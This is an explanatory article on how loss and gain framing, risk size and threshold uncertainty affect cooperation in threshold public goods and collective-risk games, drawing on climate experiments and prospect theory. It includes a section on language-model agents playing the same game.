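# Loss and gain framing in collective-risk dilemmas, and what it implies for messages about AI catastrophe

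## What are collective-risk dilemmas, and what do loss and gain frames change?

A collective-risk dilemma arises when a group will lose something valuable unless enough of its members give up something of their own. Climate change is the usual example. Cutting emissions costs each country money, and dangerous warming would harm every country, including those that cut nothing. Some people see the development of advanced AI similarly, because a company or government that slows down gives up an advantage, while everyone shares any safety that results.

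Economists and psychologists study these dilemmas with games played for real money. The rules fix what each player earns, so researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the size of the loss or only the words that describe it. Most shared outcomes can be described in a gain frame, as something the group can win or provide, or in a loss frame, as something the group can lose or must prevent. People generally dislike losing money more than they like gaining it, which may make them cooperate more under a loss frame, but the effect depends on the structure of the game.

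### From the linear game to the threshold game

In a linear public goods game, each of N players receives an endowment E and decides privately how much of it to put into a common pot. Every unit in the pot pays an amount m to every player, contributor or not. If the pot holds C in total, a player who gave c ends with

E − c + m × C

Economists call m the marginal per-capita return and set it between 1/N and 1. Because m is below 1, a player loses 1 − m on each unit given. Giving nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the player's best choice whatever the others do. Because m is above 1/N, each unit given still returns more than one unit to the group as a whole.

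Suppose three people have 10 each, and every unit given returns 0.5 to each of them. If all three give everything, each ends with 15, and if nobody gives, each ends with 10. If one person keeps everything while the other two give everything, that person ends with 20 and the givers end with 10. Real players give more than pure self-interest would lead them to. *Framing Effects in Public Goods* (Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Ponti and colleagues, 2008) describes the usual pattern, in which contributions begin about halfway between nothing and the level that is best for the group, then decline over repeated rounds without falling to zero.

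Many shared goods do not arrive by degrees, however. Three quarters of a bridge carries nobody across. In a threshold public goods game the benefit arrives only if total contributions reach a set level T, and each player then receives a reward R. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, write the payoffs as

E − c, if C is below T

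E − c + R, if C is at least T

Contributions above the threshold bring no extra benefit, and in the standard version contributors do not get their money back if the group falls short. The threshold is higher than any one person's endowment but lower than the group's combined endowment.

This rule removes the dominant strategy, because the best contribution now depends on what the others give. The game instead has several Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices from which no player can gain by changing only her own. In one equilibrium nobody gives, because a single player cannot reach T alone and would waste whatever she gave. In another everyone gives T/N, provided that R is at least T/N. If players can give any amount, there are also infinitely many unequal equilibria, in which contributions add up to exactly T and nobody gives more than R. When contributions add up to exactly T, every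 contributor is pivotal, meaning that the group would miss T without her contribution.

So the players' difficulty is partly coordination. Cadsby and Maynes ran sessions in which ten students held ten tokens each and had to contribute at least 50 in total. One group, with a reward of 7.5 tokens per person, averaged 39 tokens over the first five rounds and 0.3 over the last five, and never reached the target. Another, with a reward of 40, stayed close to 50 throughout and reached it in 15 of 25 rounds. The two groups had settled near different equilibria of the same kind of game. Andreoni and Gee (2025) observe in *Gunning for efficiency with third party enforcement in threshold public goods* that groups in experiments often struggle to coordinate on any of the efficient equilibria.

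### One game, told twice

Suppose three people hold 10 each, the target is 15, and success pays each of them 10. If each gives 5, all end with 15. If one player gave nothing instead, the group would miss the target and she would end with 10, so equal sharing is an equilibrium.

An experimenter can also describe the same game in terms of losses. Each person starts with 20, the target is still 15, and each loses 10 if the group misses it. A player who gives c ends with 20 − c if the group succeeds and 20 − c − 10 = 10 − c if it fails. These payoffs are the same as in the original description, where she ends with 10 − c + 10 = 20 − c after success and 10 − c after failure.

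| Contributions of the three players | Total | Final holdings: start with 10, win 10 on success | Final holdings: start with 20, lose 10 on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 15, 15, 15 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 7, 5, 3 | 15 | 13, 15, 17 | 13, 15, 17 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 5, 5, 10 | 5, 5, 10 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |

The match holds for every combination of contributions, provided that nobody may give more than 10 in either version. If players who start with 20 could give all 20, the versions would differ in the available choices as well as the framing. Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues use the same equivalence in their experiment. They compare a group that can obtain a good with a group that already has the good and can lose it, and show that players who care only about their final earnings should behave identically in both.

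### When failure destroys what people kept

A collective-risk dilemma is a threshold game with a different penalty. No reward follows success. Players who reach the target keep whatever they did not contribute, and players who miss it lose that remaining money with a stated probability p. On average, then, a player ends with

E − c, if C is at least T

(1 − p) × (E − c), if C is below T

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008 as a model of climate change.

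The same three people now play under this rule, with 10 each and a target of 15. If each gives 5, each keeps 5. If nobody gives, each ends with 10 × (1 − p) on average, which is 9 when p is 0.1 and 1 when p is 0.9. Meeting the target therefore leaves them with more on average only when p is above one half. More generally, a pivotal player who cares only about average earnings will contribute up to p × E to secure success. In the earlier game, she would contribute up to 10, the size of the reward, and that limit did not depend on a probability.

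The games also differ in two other ways, so changing the wording cannot turn one into the other. First, failure costs everyone the same 10 in the earlier game, but in the collective-risk dilemma it costs the most to those who kept the most. A player who has given 9 has only 1 left to protect. Second, a wasted contribution costs less in the collective-risk dilemma. If the group fails in the earlier game, a player loses a unit she would otherwise have kept. In the collective-risk dilemma she might have lost that unit anyway, so giving it costs her only 1 − p on average.

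Incentives vary considerably among collective-risk games. In *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023) gave two members of each group £20 and the other two £10, asked for £30 in total over ten rounds, and set a 50 percent probability of loss if the group fell short. They chose that probability to make cooperation and free riding equally profitable on average. A poorer player who gives half her money in a successful group keeps £5, while one who gives nothing in a failing group has an even chance of keeping £10. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, by Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), players receive ten tokens in each round, need to give an average of six each, and face an 80 percent chance of losing the rest if they fall short. Full cooperation leaves each player four tokens, compared with an average of two if nobody gives. Because the payoffs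 differ, contribution rates in these two experiments would differ even if the instructions were identically worded.

### Four things that go by the name of loss framing

Writers use "loss framing" for at least four different changes. One is an increase in the stakes. An experimenter who raises p, the probability of loss if the group fails, from 0.1 to 0.9 makes failure worse and so changes which choice is in a player's self-interest. If contributions then rise, self-interest is enough to explain it, without a theory about wording.

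A loss domain is a game whose payoffs are actual deductions from money the players already hold. The retold example becomes one if the experimenter gives each player 20 in cash, collects the contributions, and takes 10 back from everyone when the group fails. Final earnings are the same as in the gain version, but the players have held the money first.

A loss frame differs from a gain frame only in how the instructions describe the outcome. In both, the experimenter pays everyone once, at the end, but the instructions refer to either winning 10 or losing 10.

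A warning in an appeal changes still less. An appeal is a message that urges people to contribute but leaves the rules and the description of the game as they were. In a recent experiment by Møller and colleagues with 1,283 participants, every group, including the control groups, played to prevent a fictional flood. In some groups the players also read a short message in favour of cooperation before confirming their contributions, and in others they chatted with an AI assistant that argued for giving more or for giving less. Comparing these groups with the control groups measures the effect of the persuasion, but not the effect of describing the outcome as a flood to prevent, because every group received that description.

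Evidence about one of these changes does not necessarily apply to another, and their effects can be opposite. A greater probability of loss tends to raise contributions. But in *Coordinating on good and bad outcomes in threshold games*, a field experiment in Cambodia, players cooperated more and reached the threshold more often when the researchers described the game as a public good than as a public bad.

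Outside the laboratory, a message can also change both the framing and the perceived stakes. A warning about a catastrophe does not alter anyone's real payoffs, but it may alter what listeners believe about them. If a listener learns from the warning that the danger is ten times greater than he had thought, he now sees higher stakes, and his response is weak evidence about whether the same facts would have moved him less if worded hopefully. To isolate the effect of framing, a test has to hold the information constant.

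### The disease problem and prospect theory

The best-known test of this kind is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students imagined an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 percent chose the second programme.

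Choices about money followed the same pattern. Most respondents (84 percent) preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 percent chance of $1,000, although the gamble was worth slightly more on average. When they had to choose between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000, 87 percent took the gamble.

The disease problem shows that wording can change how willing people are to take risks, but it does not show that people sacrifice more to prevent losses. Respondents gave up nothing of their own, and the result of their choice did not depend on what anyone else chose.

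Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people value an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, rather than by the total wealth it leaves them with. The reference point is often, though not always, what they have now. Their example is a racegoer who has lost $140 and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1. Compared with what the racegoer has now, the bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10. But a racegoer who counts from the start of the day sees a chance to break even or a loss of $150 instead of $140, and is more likely to bet.

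A common form of the value function is

v(x) = x^a, for a gain of x

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^b, for a loss, where x is negative

The exponents a and b are below 1, so each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. For gains, this makes people cautious, since 20 is worth less than twice as much as 10. For losses, it makes them take risks, since losing 20 hurts less than twice as much as losing 10. The factor λ measures loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The theory also replaces stated probabilities with decision weights. People typically give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little.

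The best current estimate of λ is close to 2. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Tversky and Kahneman estimated 2.25 in 1992. Other reviews have found lower values. One from 2018, listed in Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), estimated λ at 1.31 from 17 studies of lotteries with both gains and losses.

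*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) drew on 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers. Its averages correspond to exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses. Results varied widely between studies and depended on how the researchers had asked the questions, so these numbers are better suited to illustration than to exact forecasts.

### Why loss aversion does not settle the matter

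But the contribution may itself feel like a loss. In the earlier example with three players and a target of 15, suppose one player believes that the other two will either give 10 between them, which makes her 5 pivotal, or give so little that the project fails whatever she does. Let q be the probability that she is pivotal. For simplicity, we set λ at 2 and ignore the exponents and decision weights.

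In the gain version, she holds 10 and takes that as her reference point. If she gives 5, she ends with either 15 (a gain of 5) or 5 (a loss of 5). If she gives nothing, she stays at 10. Because the possible loss counts double, giving is attractive only when q is above two thirds. Without loss aversion the threshold would be one half, so loss aversion discourages contributing in this version.

In the loss version she starts with 20, and every outcome she foresees leaves her with less. If she gives, she loses either 5 or 15, and if she holds back, she loses 10 for certain. λ multiplies all three losses, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and she gives whenever q is above one half. The loss frame makes her more willing to contribute because a wasted contribution is no longer the only outcome she sees as a loss.

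This advantage depends on the player's reference point, which the experimenter does not fully control. If the player in the gain version treats her 5 as already gone before she decides, she measures everything from 5, sees only gains, and needs the same one half as in the loss version. Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues identify four natural reference points for such games, because a player can see the shared good as a gain or as an averted loss, and can separately see her contribution as a loss or as a gain forgone. The instructions may determine how she sees the good without determining how she sees her contribution.

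Risk seeking can also work against cooperation. In the collective-risk dilemma with p at one half, a pivotal player chooses between paying 5 for certain and facing an even chance of losing 10. The average loss is the same and λ again drops out, so her choice depends on the exponent. At 0.71, a loss of 10 feels about 1.6 times as bad as a loss of 5, so an even chance of losing 10 feels less bad than a certain loss of 5. She refuses to pay, much as most respondents gambled when the disease problem was described in terms of deaths. The probability of disaster would have to exceed about 0.61 for her to prefer paying.

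Each player must also guess how the others will respond to the same frame. Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues point out that a player who expects the others to contribute more out of fear of losing the public good may decide that her own contribution is not needed.

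## How often do groups avert a shared loss, and how much does the size of the risk matter?

In the original collective-risk dilemma, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran in 2008, only six of 30 groups averted the loss. Each group had six students, who started with €40 each and put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared "climate account" in each of ten rounds. After every round, the players saw what the others had given. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept the money they had not contributed. If it held less, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing all of that money, depending on the condition. The researchers spent the money from successful groups on a newspaper advertisement about climate change, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens et al., 2018).

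The target requires half of the group's money. A player who gives €2 in every round pays a fair share of €20 and keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps €40 × (1 − p) on average, where p is the probability of loss.

| Probability of loss | Kept after a fair share | Kept on average if nobody gives | Most a pivotal player would give | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | €20 | €4 | €36 | 5 of 10 |
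| 50 percent | €20 | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 percent | €20 | €36 | €4 | 0 of 10 |

The fourth column is based on the assumption that players care only about their average earnings. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that, under this assumption, the game has only two kinds of equilibrium as long as loss is not certain. Either nobody gives anything, or contributions total exactly €120 and nobody gives more than p × €40, where p is the risk of loss. At 10 percent risk, six players would give at most €24 between them, so the ten groups that missed the target made no mistake. At 50 percent, players would reach the target only if everyone gave exactly €20. At 90 percent, half of the groups failed, even though four players could have paid €30 each, with the other two paying nothing, and still done better than if the group failed.

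Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, note that most groups missed the target by a small margin, which is the worst way to play. If a group stops at €118, its members have about €20.33 each left. With a 90 percent risk of losing that money, they keep about €2 on average, half of what they would have kept by giving nothing.

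Hagel, Milinski and Marotzke (2017), in *The level of climate-change mitigation depends on how humans assess the risk*, repeated the 90 percent condition with 11 groups. Seven reached the target, and the average group gave €119.80. The other four narrowly missed it and lost everything they had kept, so the average player took home €12.40 instead of the €20 each would have earned with perfect coordination.

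The 2008 success rates are rough estimates because each condition had only ten groups. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 19 and 81 percent. The difference between five successes and none is harder to attribute to chance, because a gap that large would occur only about 3 percent of the time if the level of risk had no effect.

The three conditions in the 2008 experiment differed only in the probability of the loss. Players in all three read about a climate account and a loss to avert. No group played a version that described the same payoffs as a gain, so the results don't show whether loss wording raises cooperation.

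### How risk turns free riding into coordination

In evolutionary models, where people copy whichever behaviour earns more, a higher risk can turn an ordinary free-riding problem into one where the best choice depends on what most other people do. Suppose some members of a large population always pay the fair share of €20, the rest pay nothing, and chance sorts them into groups of six. A group then succeeds only if all six pay. At 10 percent risk, refusing earns more in every possible group, so payers gradually disappear. At 90 percent risk, someone whose five partners all pay earns €16 more by paying too, while in any other group paying costs her €2 on average. Paying therefore spreads if payers make up more than about 64 percent of the population and dies out if they make up less. At 60 percent risk, this tipping point is about 92 percent. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which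 risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, extend this kind of analysis to any risk that falls as contributions rise. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, argue that fear of a known threshold likewise makes each country's best choice in climate negotiations depend on what the others do.

On this account, a larger risk helps partly because each player needs less confidence in the others before paying is worthwhile. It also matters that the danger disappears all at once when the group reaches the target.

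Hagel and colleagues tested this by making the risk fall gradually as contributions rose. In one condition, the probability of loss stayed at 90 percent until the account held €80, then fell steadily to zero at €120. In another, it fell steadily from the first euro. Only one of 11 groups reached €120 in the first condition, and none did in the second. Contributions averaged €111.60 in the first and about €87 in the second, compared with €119.80 when the risk stayed at 90 percent until the group reached the target.

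Under the steady decline, each euro lowers everyone's probability of loss by 0.75 percentage points, much as each unit in a linear public goods game adds a little to everyone's return. The group would do best by giving about €113 in total. But players who cared only about their own average earnings would settle at about €4 each, or €24 in total, because each bears the whole cost of a contribution and gets only a sixth of the benefit. The actual groups gave far more. They also took home more than the groups facing the sudden drop (€16.80 per player against €12.40), since falling a little short no longer left them with a 90 percent risk.

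Hagel and colleagues interpret their conditions as different assessments of the same danger. They argue that governments act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. If so, persuading people that a risk is larger should raise cooperation in the same way as increasing the risk itself. This is plausible, but the experiment could not separate the effect of players' beliefs from the effect of their payoffs, because both changed together.

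### Unequal players and promises

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, kept the €120 target and a 50 percent risk, but had a computer make everyone's contributions in the first three rounds. In equal groups, it contributed €2 a round for each player. In unequal groups, it contributed €4 a round for three players and nothing for the other three, so the "poor" had €28 left and the "rich" still had €40 when the players took over. Some groups could also make non-binding pledges about how much they would give, after rounds 3 and 7.

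Without pledges, five of the ten equal groups and two of the ten unequal groups succeeded. With pledges, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups did.

Five of the ten groups succeeded, compared with one in ten in the Milinski team's experiment at the same stated risk. The compulsory rounds probably explain part of the difference. After them, a player in an equal group had €34 left. Giving €14 more would leave her with €20 if the group succeeded, while refusing would leave her with €17 on average if everyone else refused too. The compulsory payments had made cooperation the better outcome for the group, even though the probability of loss was unchanged.

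The pledges seem to have worked by helping players coordinate. Groups with pledges largely did what they had announced. In the last three rounds, unequal groups pledged €32.60 on average and gave €31.80, while equal groups pledged €29.60 and gave €30. Early giving by rich players was also associated with success. In the first round they controlled, the rich gave €3.17 each in unequal groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in those that failed. This is a correlation, though, and groups that started generously may just have had more generous members. Six unequal groups succeeded with pledges and two without, a difference that is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

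Inequality does not always lower success rates either. Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, ran a larger experiment with 510 students in 85 groups. Groups that missed the target faced a two-in-three chance of losing part of their savings. When players were equal and each stood to lose 75 percent, 38 percent of groups succeeded. The success rate was 67 percent when three members stood to lose 90 percent and the other three 60 percent. It was 57 percent when endowments were unequal, at €48 and €32, and 59 percent when the poorer members also stood to lose the larger share.

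The researchers had predicted the reverse, with equal groups doing best and doubly unequal groups worst. Only the gap between 67 and 38 percent came close to significance (p = 0.06), so the safest reading is that inequality did no visible harm. Thirteen of the 22 doubly unequal groups reached the target, even though players who cared only about average earnings would have given at most about €115 between them, which is less than the target.

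People with more to lose did not pay much more. In successful groups with unequal losses, the three members who stood to lose 90 percent paid 52 percent of the total, but would have paid 60 percent if contributions had been proportional to potential losses. Most of these groups split the cost about equally. When members started with different amounts of money, the richer ones paid 61 percent, roughly in line with their share of the money. So a larger potential loss can make a group more likely to succeed without determining how its members split the cost.

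The two experiments may have produced different results on inequality because the inequality arose differently. In the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, the poor players had already given €12 each while the rich had given nothing, so giving equally from then on would have left that imbalance in place. Waichman's players started with different amounts but had made no earlier contributions.

### A month of daily games

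A laboratory session lasts about an hour, which leaves little time for shared habits to form. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, had 286 people in Spain play once a day for 28 days, in groups of six that changed daily. Each player received 100 points a day, and each group had to contribute 300. Half of the participants faced a 90 percent probability of loss for the first 14 days and a 60 percent probability for the last 14, and the rest faced the reverse order.

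Groups reached the target 75 percent of the time when the risk was 90 percent and 48 percent of the time when it was 60 percent. Cooperation left players better off than universal refusal at both levels, whereas in 2008 it did so at 90 percent risk but not at 10 percent. A player who gave a fair share kept 50 points if the group reached the target. If no one contributed, each player kept an average of 40 points at 60 percent risk and 10 at 90 percent. Average contributions were only slightly higher at the higher risk, 52.2 points compared with 48.0, but because the fair share was 50, that small increase was enough for many groups to reach the target.

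The researchers also measured social norms, meaning rules that people follow because they expect others to follow them and to think that everyone should. They asked each participant how much she would give under different assumptions about her group. Participants said they would give 34 points on average if most members gave less than 50 and thought that was enough. The average rose to 49 if most members still gave less than 50 but believed that people ought to give at least 50. Norms were also stronger at the higher risk, in that members' expectations agreed more closely with one another and with what people did and believed.

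In *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 293 new participants in June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Groups again succeeded more often when the risk was higher, whichever risk level came first. Success rose from 62 to 81 percent when the risk went from 60 to 90 percent, and fell from 78 to 31 percent when the risk went from 90 to 60 percent. The pandemic made no overall difference, as groups succeeded 63 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent in 2018.

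One of the original findings did not replicate. In 2018, contributions declined only slowly after the risk fell, which suggested that norms formed under higher risk could outlast it, but in 2020 contributions dropped immediately.

Risk may affect behaviour partly through these norms. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, fitted a model of decision-making to both Spanish experiments and to two others about a shared resource. Material payoffs influenced people's choices the least, and their own views of what one ought to do generally influenced them the most. A higher risk could still change behaviour if it makes people feel a stronger duty to contribute and expect others to feel it too.

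### Other dangers and repeated damage

Outside the laboratory, people face many risks at once. Economic theory predicts that people who already bear one risk they cannot control will be more cautious about others, and giving money to a group that may fail is a risk. Luo, de Boer and colleagues tested this prediction with 312 participants, mostly students, in *Cooperative climate action under background risk* (2025). In two of their three conditions, players faced a 20 percent chance of losing all their savings even if the group reached its target. In one of these, the researchers also multiplied savings by 1.25 to keep the average reward for success the same as without this background risk.

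The added background risk did not reduce cooperation. Fifteen of 17 groups succeeded without it, 15 of 17 with it, and 17 of 18 with the compensating multiplier. Players facing the background risk gave more in the first round, about 12.9 tokens per group compared with 10.9. But because nearly every group succeeded, the experiment could hardly have detected an improvement, and its results may not carry over to settings where cooperation is fragile.

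These success rates, between 88 and 94 percent, are also well above those of the earlier experiments at 90 percent risk. One reason may be that failure had different consequences. In the 2008 game, players who missed the target had a 90 percent chance of losing everything, while Luo's players lost 90 percent of their savings for certain. The average loss is the same, but a certain loss gives players nothing to gamble on, and people often gamble when every option looks like a loss, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. The gap could also be due to other differences in Luo's experiment, where the stakes were smaller, with 40 tokens worth €10, and the researchers used contributions to buy carbon emission certificates.

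Luo and colleagues suggest that cooperation stays high when people know clearly what they could lose to climate change. Their experiment did not test this, because every group received the same clear account of the loss. To show that communication made the difference, they would have had to give some groups a vaguer or more hopeful description of the same payoffs.

Losing money along the way does little to help groups reach the final target. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti ran the 90 percent game with 540 students in Nottingham. Two thirds of the groups also faced an intermediate deadline every second round, and each member lost money whenever the group was behind schedule. The loss was always £1 in one condition and grew from £1 to £4, £8 and finally £16 in the other. Contributions rose before the deadlines and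 fell again afterwards, and these groups reached the final target no more often than groups without intermediate losses.

The main obstacle was players who gave less than their fair share and relied on others to make up the difference. They made up about 40 percent of participants in this and other experiments, according to the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026), which describes them as a fixed type that cannot be disciplined. The evidence for that description is weak, because players could not punish one another and the researchers sorted them by their total contributions after the game, so anyone who gave £18 instead of £20 counted as an "extortioner".

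### Language-model agents in the same game

Huynh and colleagues had five commercial language models play the 2008 game: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six copies of the same model played together, with 40 units each and a shared target of 120. Each model played ten games at each of 11 levels of risk, from zero to certainty.

The models barely responded to the size of the risk. Every model except Grok gave about 20 units whether the probability of loss was 10 or 90 percent, and Grok gave about 35. All but GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero and a contribution could only waste money. In the original experiment, human groups reached the target half the time at 90 percent risk and never at 10 percent. A researcher who used these models in place of people would have missed this difference, which was the experiment's main result.

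Rewording the instructions affected contributions less than stating a goal did. The standard prompt included a climate account, a disaster and a statement that the group "must" reach its target. With more neutral wording, most models still gave nearly as much, even at zero risk. Adding that only the player's own final payment mattered reduced Claude's average contribution at zero risk to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4. With that goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at 10 percent risk (7.7 units) to a fair share at 90 percent (20.1). The neutral wording still described a loss to avoid, so this did not test loss framing against gain framing.

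Three of the models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna) mostly answered correctly when asked separately whether contributing a fair share or nothing would earn more on average. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions in the game stayed almost the same. Strong risk aversion could explain steady contributions at any positive risk, but not the contributions that Claude and Gemini made at zero risk.

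The models responded to their partners, although rarely in the most profitable way. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players who always gave nothing, always gave 2 units or always gave 4. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained between 69 and 92 percent of the variation in contributions, while risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 percent. Risk would have explained half of the variation for a player who always chose the most profitable response. Claude and Gemini almost stopped giving once the outcome was settled, but Qwen and Grok kept contributing when the account was already full or could no longer reach the target.

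People also differ in how they respond to what they expect others to give. In the month-long Spanish experiment, Szekely and colleagues found that about a quarter of participants gave less when they expected others to give more, while others did the opposite or did not adjust. A group that gives exactly its fair share has nothing to spare if one member stops early. Six copies of Gemini never missed the target, but when a copy of Qwen, which usually gave nothing in the last round, replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

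## What happens when nobody knows how much restraint is enough?

Players in the games described so far knew exactly how much their group had to give. With real dangers, people rarely know the amount needed. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* cites an estimate that the polar ice sheets have a critical threshold somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a range so wide that governments have little idea how much they must cut. In most experiments, groups usually avert the loss when they know the threshold and usually fail when they know only a wide range.

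### Why a known threshold makes the last contribution decisive

In the earlier example, three players start with 20 each, may give up to 10, and each lose 10 if the group gives less than 15. If the other two give 10 between them, the third can avoid losing 10 by giving 5. If she gives only 4, she wastes the 4 and loses the 10 as well, so the fifth unit costs her 1 and saves her 10.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5 and 25. The average is still 15, but no single unit is decisive. Each unit given within the range lowers the probability of loss by 5 percentage points. This saves her 0.5 on average but costs her 1, so she does better to keep the unit. The same unit saves the three players 1.5 in total, so as a group they would do best to give 25 and remove the risk. The coordination problem has become a free-rider problem, as in a linear public goods game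 or the game in which Hagel and colleagues made the risk fall steadily from the first euro.

A narrower range restores her incentive to give. If the threshold lies between 12 and 18, each unit within the range lowers the probability of loss by one sixth, which reduces her expected loss by about 1.7, more than the 1 it costs her. When the other two give 6 each, she does best to give 6 as well, and the group is safe. In this example, she breaks even when the range is 10 units wide, which is the loss divided by the cost of a unit.

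### Four conditions, two kinds of uncertainty

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this reasoning in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every group member €0.05. If the group missed the threshold, every member lost the same amount, regardless of how much they had kept. Players also had €20 that they could not contribute, so that nobody would end in debt. Before contributing, each player proposed a group total and pledged a contribution. Everyone saw these figures, but they were not binding.

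The loss was either exactly €15 or anywhere from €10 to €20, and the threshold was either exactly 150 chips or anywhere from 100 to 200. All values within a range were equally likely, and a computerised spinning wheel picked one after the players had contributed.

| Loss per player | Threshold (chips) | Average group contribution | Lowest and highest group | Groups that averted the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
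| €15 | 150 | 150.9 | 136 and 159 | 8 of 10 |
| €10 to €20 | 150 | 155.5 | 152 and 161 | 10 of 10 |
| €15 | 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 55 and 107 | 0 of 10 |
| €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 79.9 | 44 and 120 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not make groups less successful. A fair share of 15 chips cost €6, less than even the smallest possible loss, so players had no reason to change their plans. The two failures with a known loss and threshold each happened because one player gave far less than she had pledged. But failure always led to some loss in this experiment, so we can't infer from it how people respond when they doubt that there is any danger at all. In the Milinski team's experiment, groups succeeded less often when the loss was less likely.

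Uncertainty about the threshold made failure almost inevitable. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 gave 100 chips or fewer and had no chance of success. The other four had chances of between 7 and 20 percent, and all four failed.

The payoffs explain why. When the threshold is known and the group is exactly on target, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15.05. When the threshold lies between 100 and 200, an expensive chip lowers the probability of loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to her on average. Including the €0.05 return, she gets back €0.20 for each €1 she contributes, while the ten players together get back €2, so the group would do best to contribute all 200 chips. A cheap chip would pay for itself within the range, but the group has only 100 cheap chips, just enough to reach the bottom of the range.

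Players who cared only about their own average earnings would have given nothing. In the condition with a €15 loss and an unknown threshold, 30 percent gave nothing, and another 36 percent gave exactly ten chips, the number they could give cheaply. Wishful thinking does not seem to explain this, because these players' guesses about the threshold averaged 151 chips, almost exactly the true average. More cautious players did not give more.

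### How narrow must the range be?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, added three narrower ranges to the game, keeping the average threshold at 150 and the loss at €15. They show that full cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the width of the range is at most

X / (c − b)

Here X is the loss, c is the cost of an expensive chip, and b is the return a player receives on her own chip. With their numbers, the limit is 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Groups should therefore be able to cooperate when the threshold lies between 145 and 155, but not between 140 and 160.

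| Threshold (chips) | Player's average return on one more €1 chip | Average proposal for the group | Average total of pledges | Average group contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if decisive | 152 | 147 | 151 | 98 percent |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 158 | 151 | 154 | 80 percent |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 161 | 151 | 117 | 55 percent |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 163 | 154 | 113 | 46 percent |
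| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 18 percent |

Contributions dropped sharply where the theory predicted. With a range of 140 to 160, no group reached even the lowest possible threshold, and the highest total was 139. When uncertainty was below the limit, cooperation recovered only partly. Four of the ten groups facing a range of 145 to 155 removed the risk completely, while the other six left some chance of loss. Splitting 155 chips equally would have required 15.5 from each player, but players could give only whole chips, so some had to volunteer more than others.

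The theory was less accurate beyond the limit. Groups still gave well over 100 chips when the range was 20 or 30 wide, although the theory predicted they would give nothing. Narrowing a very wide range therefore raised contributions even when cooperation was still not an equilibrium, but none of these groups avoided the loss.

As the range widened, players pledged more but contributed less. The questionnaires from the 2012 experiment suggest that the purpose of pledges depended on whether players knew the threshold. When the loss and the threshold were both known, 71 percent of players said they had pledged mainly to announce what they would do or to build trust. When only the threshold was unknown, 66 percent said they had pledged mainly to encourage others to contribute, and 41 percent did not trust the pledges at all, compared with 2 percent when the threshold was known. Only 29 percent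 proposed the full 200 chips that would have made the group safe, and some explained that a lower target seemed more credible.

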